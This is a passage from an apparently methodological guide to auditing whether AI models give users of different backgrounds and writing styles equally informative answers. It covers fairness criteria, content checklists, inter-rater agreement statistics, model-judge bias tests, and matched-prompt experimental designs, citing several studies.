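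None of this settles whether the differences that arise from how much users participate are fair. The best argument that they are fair is that asking an assistant something is easy. A follow-up question takes a few seconds, and nobody is there to judge it. If a person leaves after one answer, the simplest explanation is that the answer was enough. Giving everyone as much detail as the most inquisitive users get would burden people who never wanted it and treat their choice as a mistake.

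The opposing argument is that people cannot ask about things they have never heard of, like the missing threshold in the blood pressure example. By the standard in *Unequal Treatment*, a preference counts only if the person understands the options, so silence after an incomplete answer does not count as a preference. People can also learn not to ask from how they have been treated, so those whose doctors seldom invited them to speak may stay quiet with an assistant too.

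A small experiment gives this second argument some support. In *Biased or Personalized?* (Entezami and Endres, 2026), 20 people recruited from a university each built a personal website with their own ChatGPT account. Half, chosen at random, first spent seven minutes sketching what they wanted. Six of these ten made sites with several pages. Of the ten who started without a plan, seven kept the layout that ChatGPT first gave them. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, and the result may not apply to requests for medical advice. Still, it suggests that how much people request depends partly on whether they have had time to think about what is possible.

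The two arguments disagree about what causes what, and this affects the size of the unjust gap. Take another invented audit, in which every user gets at least four points. Users who know the subject get two more, and so do users who don't want a short answer. The two groups look like this:

| | Formal writers | Plain writers |
|---|---|---|
| Know the subject | 80% | 20% |
| Want a short answer, among those who know the subject | 20% | 20% |
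| Want a short answer, among those who do not | 70% | 70% |
| Want a short answer, overall | 30% | 60% |
| Average points | 7.0 | 5.2 |

The auditor has decided that wanting a short answer justifies a difference in how much the assistant tells people, but that knowledge of the subject does not. Suppose people want short answers because they know little about the subject. Then the preference results from a reason the auditor has ruled out, so the auditor should compare people with equal knowledge. Among them, the two groups want short answers equally often, so the auditor subtracts nothing and the unjust gap is the full 1.8 points.

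Now suppose that a taste for short answers causes people to know less. Changing the plain writers' taste would then change their knowledge too. Plain writers who want short answers average about 4.1 points, and the others average 6.8. If 30% of plain writers wanted short answers, as formal writers do, the group would average 6.0, and the unjust gap would be only 1.0.

Duan and colleagues call the first result the marginal disparity and the second the conditional disparity. They prove that the two can differ by any amount and warn that auditors usually cannot tell from observed data which causal story is true. A common shortcut, changing the wish while leaving knowledge as it is, gives 1.2 points here. They criticize it because it can describe a population that no real change would produce. For medical or legal questions, the first story is more plausible, since most people went to school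 long before they formed habits with an assistant. An auditor who relies on that story should state it as an assumption.

A reasonable compromise is to divide the content of the answer into two kinds. Some points are *core*: without them, the user cannot judge the situation or act safely. Nobody should have to ask for these, so a gap in core points is unjust even if it arises only because some users participate more than others. For other points, such as background or the history of a treatment, how much the assistant adds can depend on the user's questions, provided it answers the same question equally well for everyone. People will disagree about which points are core, but they can debate this before the audit, when nobody knows which choice would favor the assistant.

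### Three positions on tailoring

The dispute about participation is part of a wider one about whether, and how much, an assistant should tailor its answers. Most views fall into one of three positions.

**One rule is to keep the content constant and adapt only the wording.** Everyone with the same need then gets the same points, in technical or everyday language as suits them. Mistakes do little harm, because an assistant that wrongly takes an engineer for a beginner changes only the vocabulary. The rule also protects people from omissions they cannot detect, and an auditor can check it with a single checklist.

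Its critics reply that wording and content are hard to separate, as simplified medical texts show. Explaining every term makes an answer longer, which can make the most important instruction easy to miss. Some evidence also suggests that tailored summaries help people understand what they read. Giving everyone the same content also doesn't make that content good. In the restaurant study, an average of 41.5% of the places on each list were not recommended to any of the 320 users, and comparing users with each other would not reveal this. A defender can answer most of these objections by applying the rule only to core points. Including four or five of them in every answer takes little space, but they still have to be well chosen.

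**Let each user's expected benefit decide.** On this view information is valuable for what people can do with it, so the assistant should give whichever answer is likely to help this user most. Written out, it should choose the answer *a* that makes the following sum as large as possible:

expected benefit of *a* = Σ P(*u* given the signals) × benefit of *a* to *u*

Here *u* is each kind of person the user might be, and P is the probability of that kind given what the assistant knows. A good pharmacist informally follows a similar rule, and it explains why a nurse and a worried parent should get different answers about the same drug.

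An average can hide serious losses. Suppose that 70% of people who write plainly gain one unit of benefit from a shorter answer, while 30% lose two units because they miss a warning. The average is 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1, so the rule shortens the answer for everyone in the group, including the 30% who are worse off. They are likely to be the people who differ most from the assistant's expectations. The rule can also entrench disadvantage, because someone without insurance can do less with information about an expensive treatment and so seems to benefit less from hearing about it. Supporters reply that the assistant should then ask a question before leaving anything out, or include the warning in the short answer. That is good guidance for a conversation, but it gives an auditor little to check, because nobody can observe the benefit the assistant expected.

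**Assistants should tell more to people who start with less.** Philosophers call this idea *prioritarianism*: a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. With information there is also a practical argument, because a warning is worth most to a person who has never heard it and has no doctor in the family to ask. If less informed people also ask fewer questions, an assistant that treats everyone's questions alike will tell them less, so it should volunteer more to them.

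But the assistant has to identify those people, and the easy ways to do so rely on stereotypes. An expert who types casually on a phone would get a lecture on the basics, and someone with a foreign name might too. Extra explanation can be condescending even when it is correct. The case for extra help is much stronger if the help depends on what users reveal about their knowledge, such as a misunderstanding in the question, and if it never makes anyone else's answer less informative.

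### The positions applied to six cases

The table shows what each position implies if an assistant follows it strictly.

| Case | Constant content | Expected benefit | More for those with less |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user writes that she is a nurse | Same points in technical terms | More on dosing, fewer basics | Same points, no extra help |
| A name suggests an ethnic group | No change | A change, if the name predicts what helps | More explanation, if the group knows less on average |
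| A user writes plainly | Same points in plain words | Fewer points, if that helps on average | Same points with added explanation |
| A user requests a short answer | Same points in fewer words | A short answer | A short answer that keeps the warnings |
| The user is 14 | Same points in simpler words | Content that fits the child's needs and risks | More explanation and advice on where to get help |
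| An ordinary user requests hazardous detail reserved for verified professionals | The detail for everyone or for no one | Refusal, if harm to other people counts | No clear guidance |

Leaving out basics that a nurse already knows is harmless, and she can ask for them if the assistant has misjudged her. But when the assistant withholds useful information from a parent because the parent hasn't mentioned a profession, the parent loses something and may never notice. An auditor should therefore worry more about what is missing from the answer to the parent than from the answer to the nurse.

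For names, keeping content constant gives the right result, and the other two positions can give badly wrong ones. A name is weak evidence of what an individual needs, and users rarely give it to tell the assistant what they need. Entezami and Endres found that names and ages can affect an assistant's work well outside medicine. They had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 build 800 websites from prompts that differed only in the user's name and age. GPT-4.1 wrote about 17% less code for personal websites when the user was older, while DeepSeek wrote larger online shops for older users. DeepSeek also divided its shops into an average of 5.45 files for men and 4.31 for women. Nothing in the task required these differences, but they don't show that anyone got a worse website, because more code or more files don't make a website better.

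Users are unlikely to catch such differences. In interviews after the experiment, 13 of 20 participants reported that ChatGPT had personalized its work. All 13 gave examples of content, such as a skills section filled in from earlier conversations, and nobody mentioned the layout or the code. Participants generally liked personalization that saved them effort or used facts relevant to the task, and disliked it when ChatGPT brought up unrelated conversations. Judging personalization by its relevance to the task is close to the need-based definition. However, the participants were aged 19 to 36 and saw only their own websites, so their approval is not evidence that other people got equally good ones.

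The choice of position matters most for plainly worded questions, because so many people write that way and because expected benefit can justify telling them less. Constant content is the safer rule for core points. Beyond that minimum, the assistant should also follow the third position and correct any misunderstanding in a plainly worded question without being asked.

The strict version of constant content doesn't work when a user asks for a short answer, because ten points squeezed into two sentences would all be unclear. The assistant should respect the request, but few people who ask for a short answer mean that they would rather not hear when to call an ambulance. Keeping the core points and dropping the rest respects the request and meets the condition that preferences be informed.

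A child may need different information from an adult. Doses depend on weight, for example, and a 14-year-old may need to know which adult to tell. Age is an allowed reason for a different answer when the assistant has good evidence of it. If the assistant only guesses age from a casual style, adults who write casually will get answers meant for children. An auditor can test for this with a matched pair in which both users are adults and only the style differs.

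None of the three positions was designed for hazardous detail, which assistants withhold to protect other people, regardless of what the user needs. This restriction can be fair even though it creates a large gap between professionals and everyone else. The auditor should check whether the assistant applies it evenly. Two unverified users with different names should get the same refusal and the same safe information around it, and the assistant should not treat confident professional vocabulary as verification.

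These cases favor telling every user the same core points. Beyond those, the assistant can include what it expects to benefit each user, as long as it relies on what the user has said, and it can volunteer more to users who reveal that they know less.

### What developers' own rules require

Developers have written rules relevant to some of these cases. OpenAI publishes a document, the *Model Spec*, on how its models should behave. The 2025 versions instruct the models to apply the same standards in similar situations, not to let demographic details influence decisions unless the law or the context requires it, and not to be condescending or patronizing.

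Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to share relevant information by default, although other considerations, including hazards to third parties, can outweigh this. It also lists needless caveats and unrequested lectures as faults of an overcautious assistant. Anthropic wants Claude to adjust its answers when there are signs that a user is a minor, but not to assume a user's age from inconclusive evidence. The constitution also suggests that Claude could give more latitude to someone asking about maximum medication doses if that person is probably a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes lie about their profession.

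These rules are compatible with the need-based definition but less precise. "Similar situations" could mean the same symptoms, or the same symptoms and the same apparent education, so an auditor has to choose. The rules are still useful in an audit because a developer will find it hard to dismiss a gap that violates its own published standard. Both companies revise these documents, so the auditor should record which version was in force when the assistant answered.

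### A form to complete before collecting data

The auditor should sort the reasons for a difference before sending the first request. Once the results are in, it is tempting to discover that an awkward gap reflects a difference in need. For each user signal or other possible reason, the auditor can work through these questions in order and stop at the first "yes":

1. Does it change what the user needs to know or do? If so, allow it, and write a separate checklist for each need.
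2. Is it a stated wish for less, from someone with a fair idea of what "less" leaves out? If so, allow it for points outside the core.
3. Does the difference protect other people from a serious hazard? If so, allow it, and test whether the assistant applies the same condition to everyone.
4. Does it indicate only the user's group or style of writing? If so, disallow it.
5. Does it carry some information about need but also go along with advantage? If so, mark it as disputed, and plan to report the gap both with and without an allowance for it.

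A reason that gets five "no" answers has no justification, and the auditor should disallow it. The completed form for the question about a home blood pressure reading might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Shared need | Decide what to do about a reading of 184/122 without symptoms |
| Core points | The 180/120 threshold; measure again; call a doctor if it is still high; the symptoms that mean calling 911 |
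| Other points | Causes of a temporary rise; long-term risks; how to take a reading properly |
| Signals to vary | Formal or plain wording; first name; stated job |
| Allowed reasons | Pregnancy and existing illness, identical in every prompt; a request for a short answer, in a separate test |
| Disallowed reasons | Wording; name |
| Disputed reasons | Number of follow-up questions; a stated job as a nurse |
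| Participation | The same scripts with zero, one and three follow-up questions, and the gap at each |
| Causal assumption | Knowing less leads people to ask less |
| Exceptions for hazard | None |
| Developer's rule | Name and date of the version in force |
| Verdict | Unjust if a gap in core points is larger than chance would explain, however it arose; for other points, unjust only if the gap remains when users ask the same questions |

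## Score how informative an answer is

After deciding which differences are fair, an auditor needs to score how informative each answer is. The auditor can count its words, count its factual claims, check it against a list of points, rate how easily a reader could act on it, or test what readers understood. These methods are listed from least to most effort, and the easiest ones can score the less informative of two answers higher.

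### Words, claims and reading level

A word count requires no judgment and measures how much the user has to read, but it ignores content. The vague blood pressure answer scores higher, by 59 words to 46. An assistant can raise its count with sympathy or repetition. Word counts are still worth recording because an auditor needs them to check whether long answers get undeserved credit on other measures.

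Counting separate factual claims leaves out expressions of sympathy, but the result depends on how the auditor splits up lists. If a list counts as one claim, the vague answer makes six claims and the useful one makes four. If every item counts, the vague answer makes eight and the useful one makes ten, because the useful answer's list of emergency symptoms counts as seven claims. Either way, trivial and vital claims count equally, as they do in utterance counts, and an assistant can raise its score by adding true but irrelevant facts.

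Someone also has to check that the claims are correct. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) had five models write plain-language summaries of medical research. GPT-5.2 then checked the explanations the models had added against five excerpts from the medical literature. The excerpts supported 67% of the added claims in GPT-4o's standard summaries, but only 52% when the prompt included details about the reader. Some of the other claims may be true but missing from the excerpts, so counting only supported claims could penalize an assistant for useful explanations.

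Reading-level formulas also work by counting. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The formula depends only on the length of sentences and words. It gives "Take two pills a day" and "Take ten pills a day" the same grade of −1.8, which is below first grade, even though the second could be an overdose.

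Chan and colleagues measured reading level and content separately and found that different models did best on each. When the prompt included a reader's details, the reading level of summaries by a small model, Qwen3-4B, differed by about 2.0 grades from that of the websites the reader normally used, while GPT-5.2's differed by 3.6 grades. But GPT-5.2 supplied 55% of the extra explanations that readers had asked for, compared with 38% for Qwen3-4B. People can't use an answer they don't understand, so an auditor should report reading level too, but separately.

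### Coverage of a content checklist

A content checklist gives credit only for points that matter to the user's need. The form in the previous section lists seven points for the blood pressure question, four of them core. Adding "keep a record of your readings for the doctor" makes eight.

Suppose an auditor scores two new answers. Answer A covers seven points in 300 words but leaves out the symptoms that require calling 911. Answer B covers all four core points and one other in 180 words.

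| Measure | Answer A | Answer B | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points covered, out of eight | 7 (88%) | 5 (63%) | How much did the user learn overall? |
| Core points covered, out of four | 3 (75%) | 4 (100%) | Can the user act safely? |
| Points per 100 words | 2.3 | 2.8 | How much must the user read for each useful point? |

Answer A scores higher on coverage, and answer B scores higher on points per 100 words. Points per 100 words can show whether an assistant pads its answers for some users, but it measures informativeness poorly. For example, "Measure again, and call your doctor if it's still high" makes two points in ten words, or 20 per 100. That is well above the score of either answer, even though it omits the threshold and the emergency symptoms. Coverage is therefore a better basis for calculating an informativeness gap. If the auditor worries that people will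 stop reading early, the auditor can apply the same checklist to just the first 100 words.

Giving core points extra weight seems an obvious way to recognize that A's omission is serious. If each core point counts *w* times as much as any other point, the scores are:

A = 3*w* + 4 and B = 4*w* + 1

A wins if *w* is 2, B wins if *w* is 4, and they tie at 3. No fact about blood pressure makes one of these weights correct, so the result depends on which weight the auditor chooses. Reporting core points separately, along with the percentage of answers that contain all of them, is clearer. Of these two answers, only B contains them all. An auditor who needs a single total should fix the weight in advance and show whether other weights change the conclusion.

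An assistant can also get credit by mentioning a point without explaining it. "Watch for warning signs" refers to the emergency symptoms but doesn't name any. Partial credit helps here, and Lopez-Garcia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring Physician Risk Communication in Prostate Cancer Using Large Language Models*, provide a good model. They scored 487 passages from 20 consultations on how precisely doctors described a risk. For side effects, the scale runs as follows:

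| Score | What the doctor tells the patient |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the side effect |
| 1 | Its name only |
| 2 | A description, such as "unlikely to affect you" |
| 3 | A number, such as "30% will experience it" |
| 4 | A number with a time, such as "10% at 1 year" |
| 5 | A number with a time, based on this patient's characteristics |

Three levels are enough for most checklists: absent, vague and specific. "Specific" would be a bad target for an assistant with little information about the user, because it could reach that level only by inventing a personal estimate. The auditor should give wrong statements no credit and count them separately, so that extra points can't offset a dangerous error.

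### Write a checklist that doesn't assume an expert

A checklist can build in the assumption that everyone needs the answer a specialist would want. In the *MIRA* audit, Xu and colleagues wrote a checklist for each of their 60 questions, based on medical guidelines. The one on folic acid and birth defects includes:

- the vitamin's role in DNA synthesis and methylation, a chemical process in cells
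- the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, in the third and fourth weeks
- the standard dose of 0.4 mg a day, from at least three months before conception through the first trimester
- the higher dose of 4–5 mg a day for women at high risk

A woman planning a pregnancy needs to know the two doses, but she can take the right one without knowing about methylation. If an assistant omitted only methylation when the question was plainly worded, its completeness score would fall even though the user had lost little. Xu and colleagues describe two real pairs of answers that show how omissions differ in importance. In one, the less informative answer scored a point worse because it left out a mechanism involving a fetal enzyme. In the other, the difference in scores was larger because the answer omitted the numerical cut-off for a low glycemic index, which people can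 use to choose food.

The auditor can avoid this problem by applying the test for core points to each item on the draft list. An item that fails may still belong among the other points, especially if the user asked how something works.

Each point on the checklist should describe an idea and give examples of acceptable wording. For example, "The top number is over 180 or the bottom one is over 120" should get full credit for the blood pressure threshold. To test the checklist, an evaluator can write two good answers, one for a specialist and one for a lay reader, and have a colleague score both. If the lay answer loses core points, the checklist is probably testing vocabulary.

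One expert's checklist isn't enough. In *RELAY*, three medical annotators independently chose comprehension questions for the same ten research abstracts, and their choices overlapped by only 41% (the number of questions in common divided by the number chosen by anyone in the comparison). Two experts should therefore draft checklists separately and resolve their differences. People who resemble the users should review the result, since they may notice practical omissions, such as what to do without a regular doctor. Nobody should use an assistant's answer as the first draft, because the checklist would then favor models that give similar answers.

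### Actionability and comprehension

*Actionability* is how well an answer equips someone to take the next step. *MIRA* scores it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). "See a doctor" by itself scores 4 or 5, while advice to seek care if symptoms last more than 48 hours or a fever exceeds 38.5°C scores 1. The score separates answers that cover the same facts but differ in how clearly they tell the user what to do.

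An assistant can get a good actionability score with precise instructions that are wrong, so the auditor also has to check accuracy. Correct instructions can also be impossible to follow, such as advice to see a specialist tomorrow when the user can't afford one. Some questions don't call for any action, and Xu and colleagues didn't score those for actionability.

The most direct method is to give people the answer and test what they understood. In *RELAY*, 50 lay readers each read three expert-written summaries. They then asked a chatbot about three other studies and read summaries personalized to their questions. They averaged 9.8 on comprehension questions after the personalized summaries and 9.0 after the expert-written ones. This doesn't prove that personalization helped, because the summaries also differed in length and style, readers had questioned a chatbot about only one set, and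 everyone read the expert-written ones first.

The study's most useful finding for an auditor is that readers were poor judges of what they had understood. They rated each summary on nine qualities, including informativeness, and the ratings barely correlated with comprehension (no stronger than 0.08 in either direction).

Comprehension tests have their own weaknesses. People who already know the subject can score well after reading a poor answer, and easy questions produce so many perfect scores that they hide differences between answers. An auditor must also base the questions on what the user needs to know. If the questions come from the answer itself, a reader can get full marks even when the answer omits half the core points.

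These tests are also slow. Participants in *RELAY* spent an average of 88 minutes on the study, and only 50 of the 128 eligible people finished it. For most audits, it makes sense to score every answer with a checklist and run a comprehension test on a small sample to check whether better coverage leads to better understanding.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest check on a set of scores is how often two scorers agree, but they will sometimes agree by luck.

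Suppose two people check the same answers against a list of points. One marks 75% of the points as present and the other marks 70%. If they marked points at random at these rates, they would both mark a point as present 52.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.70) and both mark it as absent 7.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.30). They would therefore agree on 60% of the points by chance.

Now suppose that they actually agree on 85%. *Cohen's kappa* is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, as a fraction of the most they could have achieved:

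κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement and higher values as almost perfect.

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can reverse the order of two results. The two annotators in the prostate cancer study agreed on 85% of passages about the outlook for the cancer and 87% of those about urinary irritation. But 65% of the urinary passages had a final score of 0, so the annotators would have agreed on them more often by chance. Using the final scores to estimate chance agreement gives about 25% for the first topic and 46% for the second. The kappas are roughly 0.81 and 0.76, so agreement was weaker on urinary irritation after correcting for chance.

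For scores on a scale, auditors often use *quadratic weighted kappa*, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference.

### How well people and model judges agree

People who code medical visits usually agree well with each other, but less on some behaviors. In their review, Verlinde and colleagues list a reliability of 0.82 for doctors' information-giving in Street's study of 41 patients. In a study of 537 patients that used Roter's system, reliability was 0.76 for doctors' talk and 0.81 for patients' talk. For Street's participation scheme, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.97 depending on the behavior and the study. Verlinde and colleagues don't always name the statistic, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

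Structured questions seem to make scoring more consistent. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five people rated 252 chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease. A single rater's reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.84 on DISCERN and 0.86 on EQIP, two questionnaires for assessing health information. It was 0.65 for overall accuracy and 0.55 for empathy. Averaging all five raters' scores raised reliability to 0.90 for accuracy and 0.86 for empathy, so an auditor can also compensate for a vague scale by using more raters.

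A *model judge* can score thousands of answers, but the auditor needs to compare a sample of its scores with human ones. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini as the judge in *MIRA* and compared its scores with those of human annotators on 230 answers. Weighted kappa was 0.79 for underinformative simplification, 0.82 for completeness and 0.77 for actionability. The judge and the annotators agreed perfectly on refusals and disclaimers, but this is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because almost every answer had the same score.

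A model judge that agrees with people on one task may not agree with them on another. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers and decide whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, then repeated this for race. GPT-4o's ratings for gender correlated at 0.86 with average human ratings. In comparisons with white users, the correlations were 0.75 for Asian users, 0.67 for Black users and 0.34 for Hispanic users.

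The researchers also had the judge choose which answer used simpler language, a test closer to informativeness than the judgments about stereotypes. Its correlation with people was only 0.48. In one pair of answers to a grammar question, the judge was completely certain that the first was simpler, while people leaned slightly towards the second.

### Automatic coding of clinical conversations

Researchers now use language models to code medical visits as well, mainly to save time. *An Agentic AI System for Multi-Framework Communication Coding* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a person needs 60 to 90 minutes to code a 30-minute recording. The paper's system, MOSAIC, takes five to eight minutes and costs about $1.25 per transcript. Two copies of GPT-4o code the transcript independently, and GPT-5.2 settles their disagreements.

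MOSAIC's overall F1 score on 120 visits was high (95.6%, apparently better than most human coders) mainly because most speaker turns had no label. Human coders left 40,271 of the 41,125 turns unlabeled, so a program that never applied a label would match them on 98% of turns, with a kappa of zero. In the study's supplement, MOSAIC's F1 was 0.976 for "no label", but 0.024 for patients' questions and 0.031 for their assertive responses. These are two of the three behaviors in Street's measure of participation, so this version of MOSAIC would be useless for measuring it.

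*Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* (Cardozo, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports kappa for each type of talk. GPT-4.1 and two trained people coded 72 messages from practice counseling sessions in Spanish. Kappa between the model and the people was 0.91 for giving information but 0.00 for "complex reflections", in which a counselor restates the meaning or feeling behind a remark. All three also completed a 21-item checklist for each session. Kappa was only 0.53 between the two people, and 0.67 between GPT-4.1 and one of them. Yes-or-no items evidently still need careful definitions. These figures are all very uncertain because they come from only two sessions.

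Lopez-Garcia and colleagues had better results with a narrower task. Given the scoring rules, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step, GPT-4o had F1 scores of 85% to 92% against the final human scores, depending on the topic. Before the two annotators discussed their differences, their agreement was 83% to 87%. The three studies suggest that models can code explicit information well but have trouble with rare behaviors and with meanings that depend on context or tone.

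Automation also preserves any faults in the coding scheme, even if the model applies the scheme perfectly. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) argues that Roter's system and similar ones do not adequately capture cultural differences in how people conduct a visit, such as who controls the conversation.

### Test the judge for bias

A model judge may respond to the same user signals as the assistant. For example, it may accept a simpler answer as complete when the question is plainly worded. The audit would then miss a real gap. The judge may also favor long answers, technical vocabulary or the style of models related to it. Reward models can have similar biases, which affect training.

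The best precaution is to withhold information that the judge doesn't need. It can score every answer against the checklist and one neutral version of the question, without the user's name or original wording. When Eloundou and colleagues told their judge which group had received each answer, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. They also presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because judges can favor an answer for its position.

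An auditor can test for the remaining biases by changing answers in ways that have a known correct effect:

1. Add 100 words of reassurance that contain no checklist points. The score should stay the same.
2. Rewrite a technical answer in everyday words, or in another dialect, and keep every point. The score should stay the same.
3. Delete one point. The score for that point should fall and the others should not change.
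4. If the judge must see the user's wording, show it one answer with the formal question and then with the plain one. The score should stay the same.

Using a judge from another developer is a reasonable way to check whether scores depend on the judge and the assistant being related models, but it may not improve accuracy. Eloundou and colleagues tried six Llama and Claude models, and most agreed with people no better than GPT-4o did. The main exception was Llama 3.1 405B, which reached a correlation of 0.69 for Hispanic users, compared with GPT-4o's 0.34. In *Coexistence of AI Nurse and AI-Simulated Patient in Nursing Education*, two Claude models agreed with each other almost as closely as two nursing experts did (kappa of 0.74 versus 0.77), but this is weak evidence that the models were right, because related models may make the same mistakes.

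Human scorers need similar precautions. The coder in the children's surgery study by Lowe and colleagues could hear cues to parents' race, but an auditor can easily remove such cues from written answers.

Finally, the auditor should compare the judge's errors between the groups in the audit. In *MIRA*, the judge's simplification scores averaged 0.17 points more lenient than human scores for models outside the GPT family, and 0.04 points more lenient for GPT-5.4. The judge showed no sign of favoring its own family, although only 27 of the 230 answers came from GPT-5.4.

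The judge's leniency cancels out if it is the same for both wordings of a question. If it differs, it can create a gap or hide one. Even a small difference matters, because the effect of low-literacy wording in *MIRA* was only about 0.12 points. Xu and colleagues report the judge's errors by model family, but not by wording. Their agreement figures suggest that with 115 human-scored answers for each wording, an auditor could estimate the difference in leniency only to within about 0.10 points, nearly the size of the effect. Reducing that margin to 0.05 points would take almost 500 answers for each wording.

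## Compare users and calculate the gap

Once an auditor can score answers reliably, they can calculate the gap by subtracting the average score for one set of requests from the average for another. The meaning of the gap depends on how the auditor chose the two sets. An experiment that changes only one signal about the user can show that the signal caused the gap, but it relies on artificial requests. The auditor can use records of real conversations instead, but those users also differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

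### Change what the assistant knows about the user

The simplest experiment puts a short biography of the user before the question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) did this with 1,817 multiple-choice questions. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin, and the control had no biography. Because the question stays the same, any difference in the answers beyond chance must come from the biography.

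The typical flaw in user biographies is caricature. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a language model to write many of theirs, and acknowledge that these were exaggerated and may have inflated the results. In one refusal, Claude referred to the user's life in a "small village", so that biography evidently conveyed more than schooling. An auditor can reduce the problem by writing several biographies for each trait and adding one unrelated to the trait, since any extra text may change an answer.

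Swapping a name changes much less of the prompt. It is also realistic, because ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats when Eloundou and colleagues wrote their study. But a name is an ambiguous signal that can suggest gender, ethnicity, age and class all at once, and the model may ignore it. Even if swapping names makes no difference, the assistant may still treat people differently when their group is apparent in other ways. Results also depend on where the name appears. Eloundou and colleagues found about twice as many harmful gender stereotypes when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the user's custom instructions.

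Two large comparisons suggest that no single signal of identity can represent a group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 14.8 million requests for health, legal and salary advice. Names, earlier conversations and direct statements signaled race and gender, and dialect also signaled race. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals of race produced clearly opposite results, and the same was true of gender. An auditor using only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the difference in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

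In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of signalling a user's identity to seven models. They looked for differences by age, gender and ethnicity on eight tasks, giving 24 combinations of attribute and task. Names in the system prompt produced a significant difference in one combination, earlier conversations by real people (the most natural signal) in nine, and statements by the user ("I am…") in 20. They suggest that a model may interpret an unprompted statement about identity as a request to tailor the answer.

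Most of the answers in both studies were a yes, a no or a number, so the results don't show how much information anyone received. Still, an auditor should use at least two kinds of signal and report the results for each separately, because an average could hide opposite effects.

### Change how the user asks

Rewording a question tests how an assistant responds to wording, a signal that every user sends. For the *MIRA* audit, GPT-5.4 wrote eight versions of each health question, and Xu and colleagues added fixed openings, such as a greeting or a reference to a guideline, to make 72 prompts per question. They varied formality and health literacy independently, so they could separate the effect of a casual style from the effect of non-technical vocabulary.

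Flawed rewordings typically ask for something different. One formal prompt asks for the HPV vaccine's "mechanism of immune protection", while a plain one asks how the shot helps "protect the body". An answer that the vaccine prevents infections that can lead to cancer would satisfy only the second request. Another version asks how the vaccine protects "the immune system", which vaccines don't do. In a third case, the plain version replaces the name of an anxiety questionnaire, the GAD-7, with "7-question checklist", so the assistant has to work out which checklist the user means. A few such mismatches don't invalidate an audit of 60 questions, but they could account for part of an effect as small as 0.12 points.

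Translating a request into another dialect also changes its grammar. Tonneau and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to translate prompts into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker reviewed the results. "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" became "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days." Some readers might take this to mean the weight loss has stopped, and speakers of the dialect can best judge whether that reading is right.

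Even with a perfect translation, the auditor can't tell whether the model responded to the speaker's apparent race or to the grammar. Tonneau and colleagues found that OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than the other models' answers. The user gets a worse answer in either case, but the remedy may differ. Adding a third version in casual standard English would help separate the effects of dialect and informality.

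### Test whether a matched pair really matches

The two authors who checked the *MIRA* rewrites knew what each question was supposed to mean, and such reviewers can easily read that meaning into a flawed version. A stricter test uses readers who see only one version:

1. Show the formal version to three people and the plain version to three others, without telling them that another version exists.
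2. Ask each reader to write one sentence about what the user needs to find out or decide, and to list the points that a good answer must contain.
3. Mix the six sentences with some about a similar but different question. Give them all to another person, who has not seen the questions, to sort by need.
4. Keep the pair if the six sentences end up together and both groups of readers list the same core points. Otherwise, rewrite the pair and test it on new readers.
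5. Finally, ask the original readers what they would guess about the user. If their guesses are the same for both versions, the signal may be too weak to test.

The two vaccine questions would probably fail step 4, because only readers of the formal version would list how the immune system responds. The auditor should finish this test before collecting any answers.

Strict matching may understate the gap that users experience. People who write plainly may also leave out details, such as how long a symptom has lasted. A matched pair removes that difference, so it measures only the effect of wording.

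### Replay real chats or recruit real people

Eloundou and colleagues took the first message from each of many real chats and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. This avoids invented questions, but it works only for the first message. After a different first answer, the user might have written something else, so the rest of the recorded chat no longer fits. The method therefore misses any gap that develops over several turns. It also misses differences in what each group asks about and how it writes, because it tests both names with the same message.

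A trial with real people can measure those later turns. The auditor could recruit people with different levels of education, give them all the same facts about a medical problem, and let them question the assistant for as long as they like. Each person's score would be the number of checklist points they had received by the end. This comes closest to measuring the gap users experience, but it can't show that education caused the gap, because the auditor can't assign education at random.

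The auditor can, however, randomly assign what the assistant sees. For half the participants, a program could rewrite each message in neutral language before passing it on. If the gap is smaller in that half, wording contributes to it. Such studies typically have small samples and participants with artificial motives, and someone acting out an illness may give up sooner than someone who has it. Weeber and colleagues mention a study that compared invented profiles with real users and found the profiles a promising substitute, but it covered only 13 questions and two commercial models.

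### Analyze logs: the Anthropic Economic Index

Logs record the needs of a very large number of real users. Their typical flaw is that people who write differently also tend to ask for different things. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index is a good example of how easily logs can be overinterpreted.

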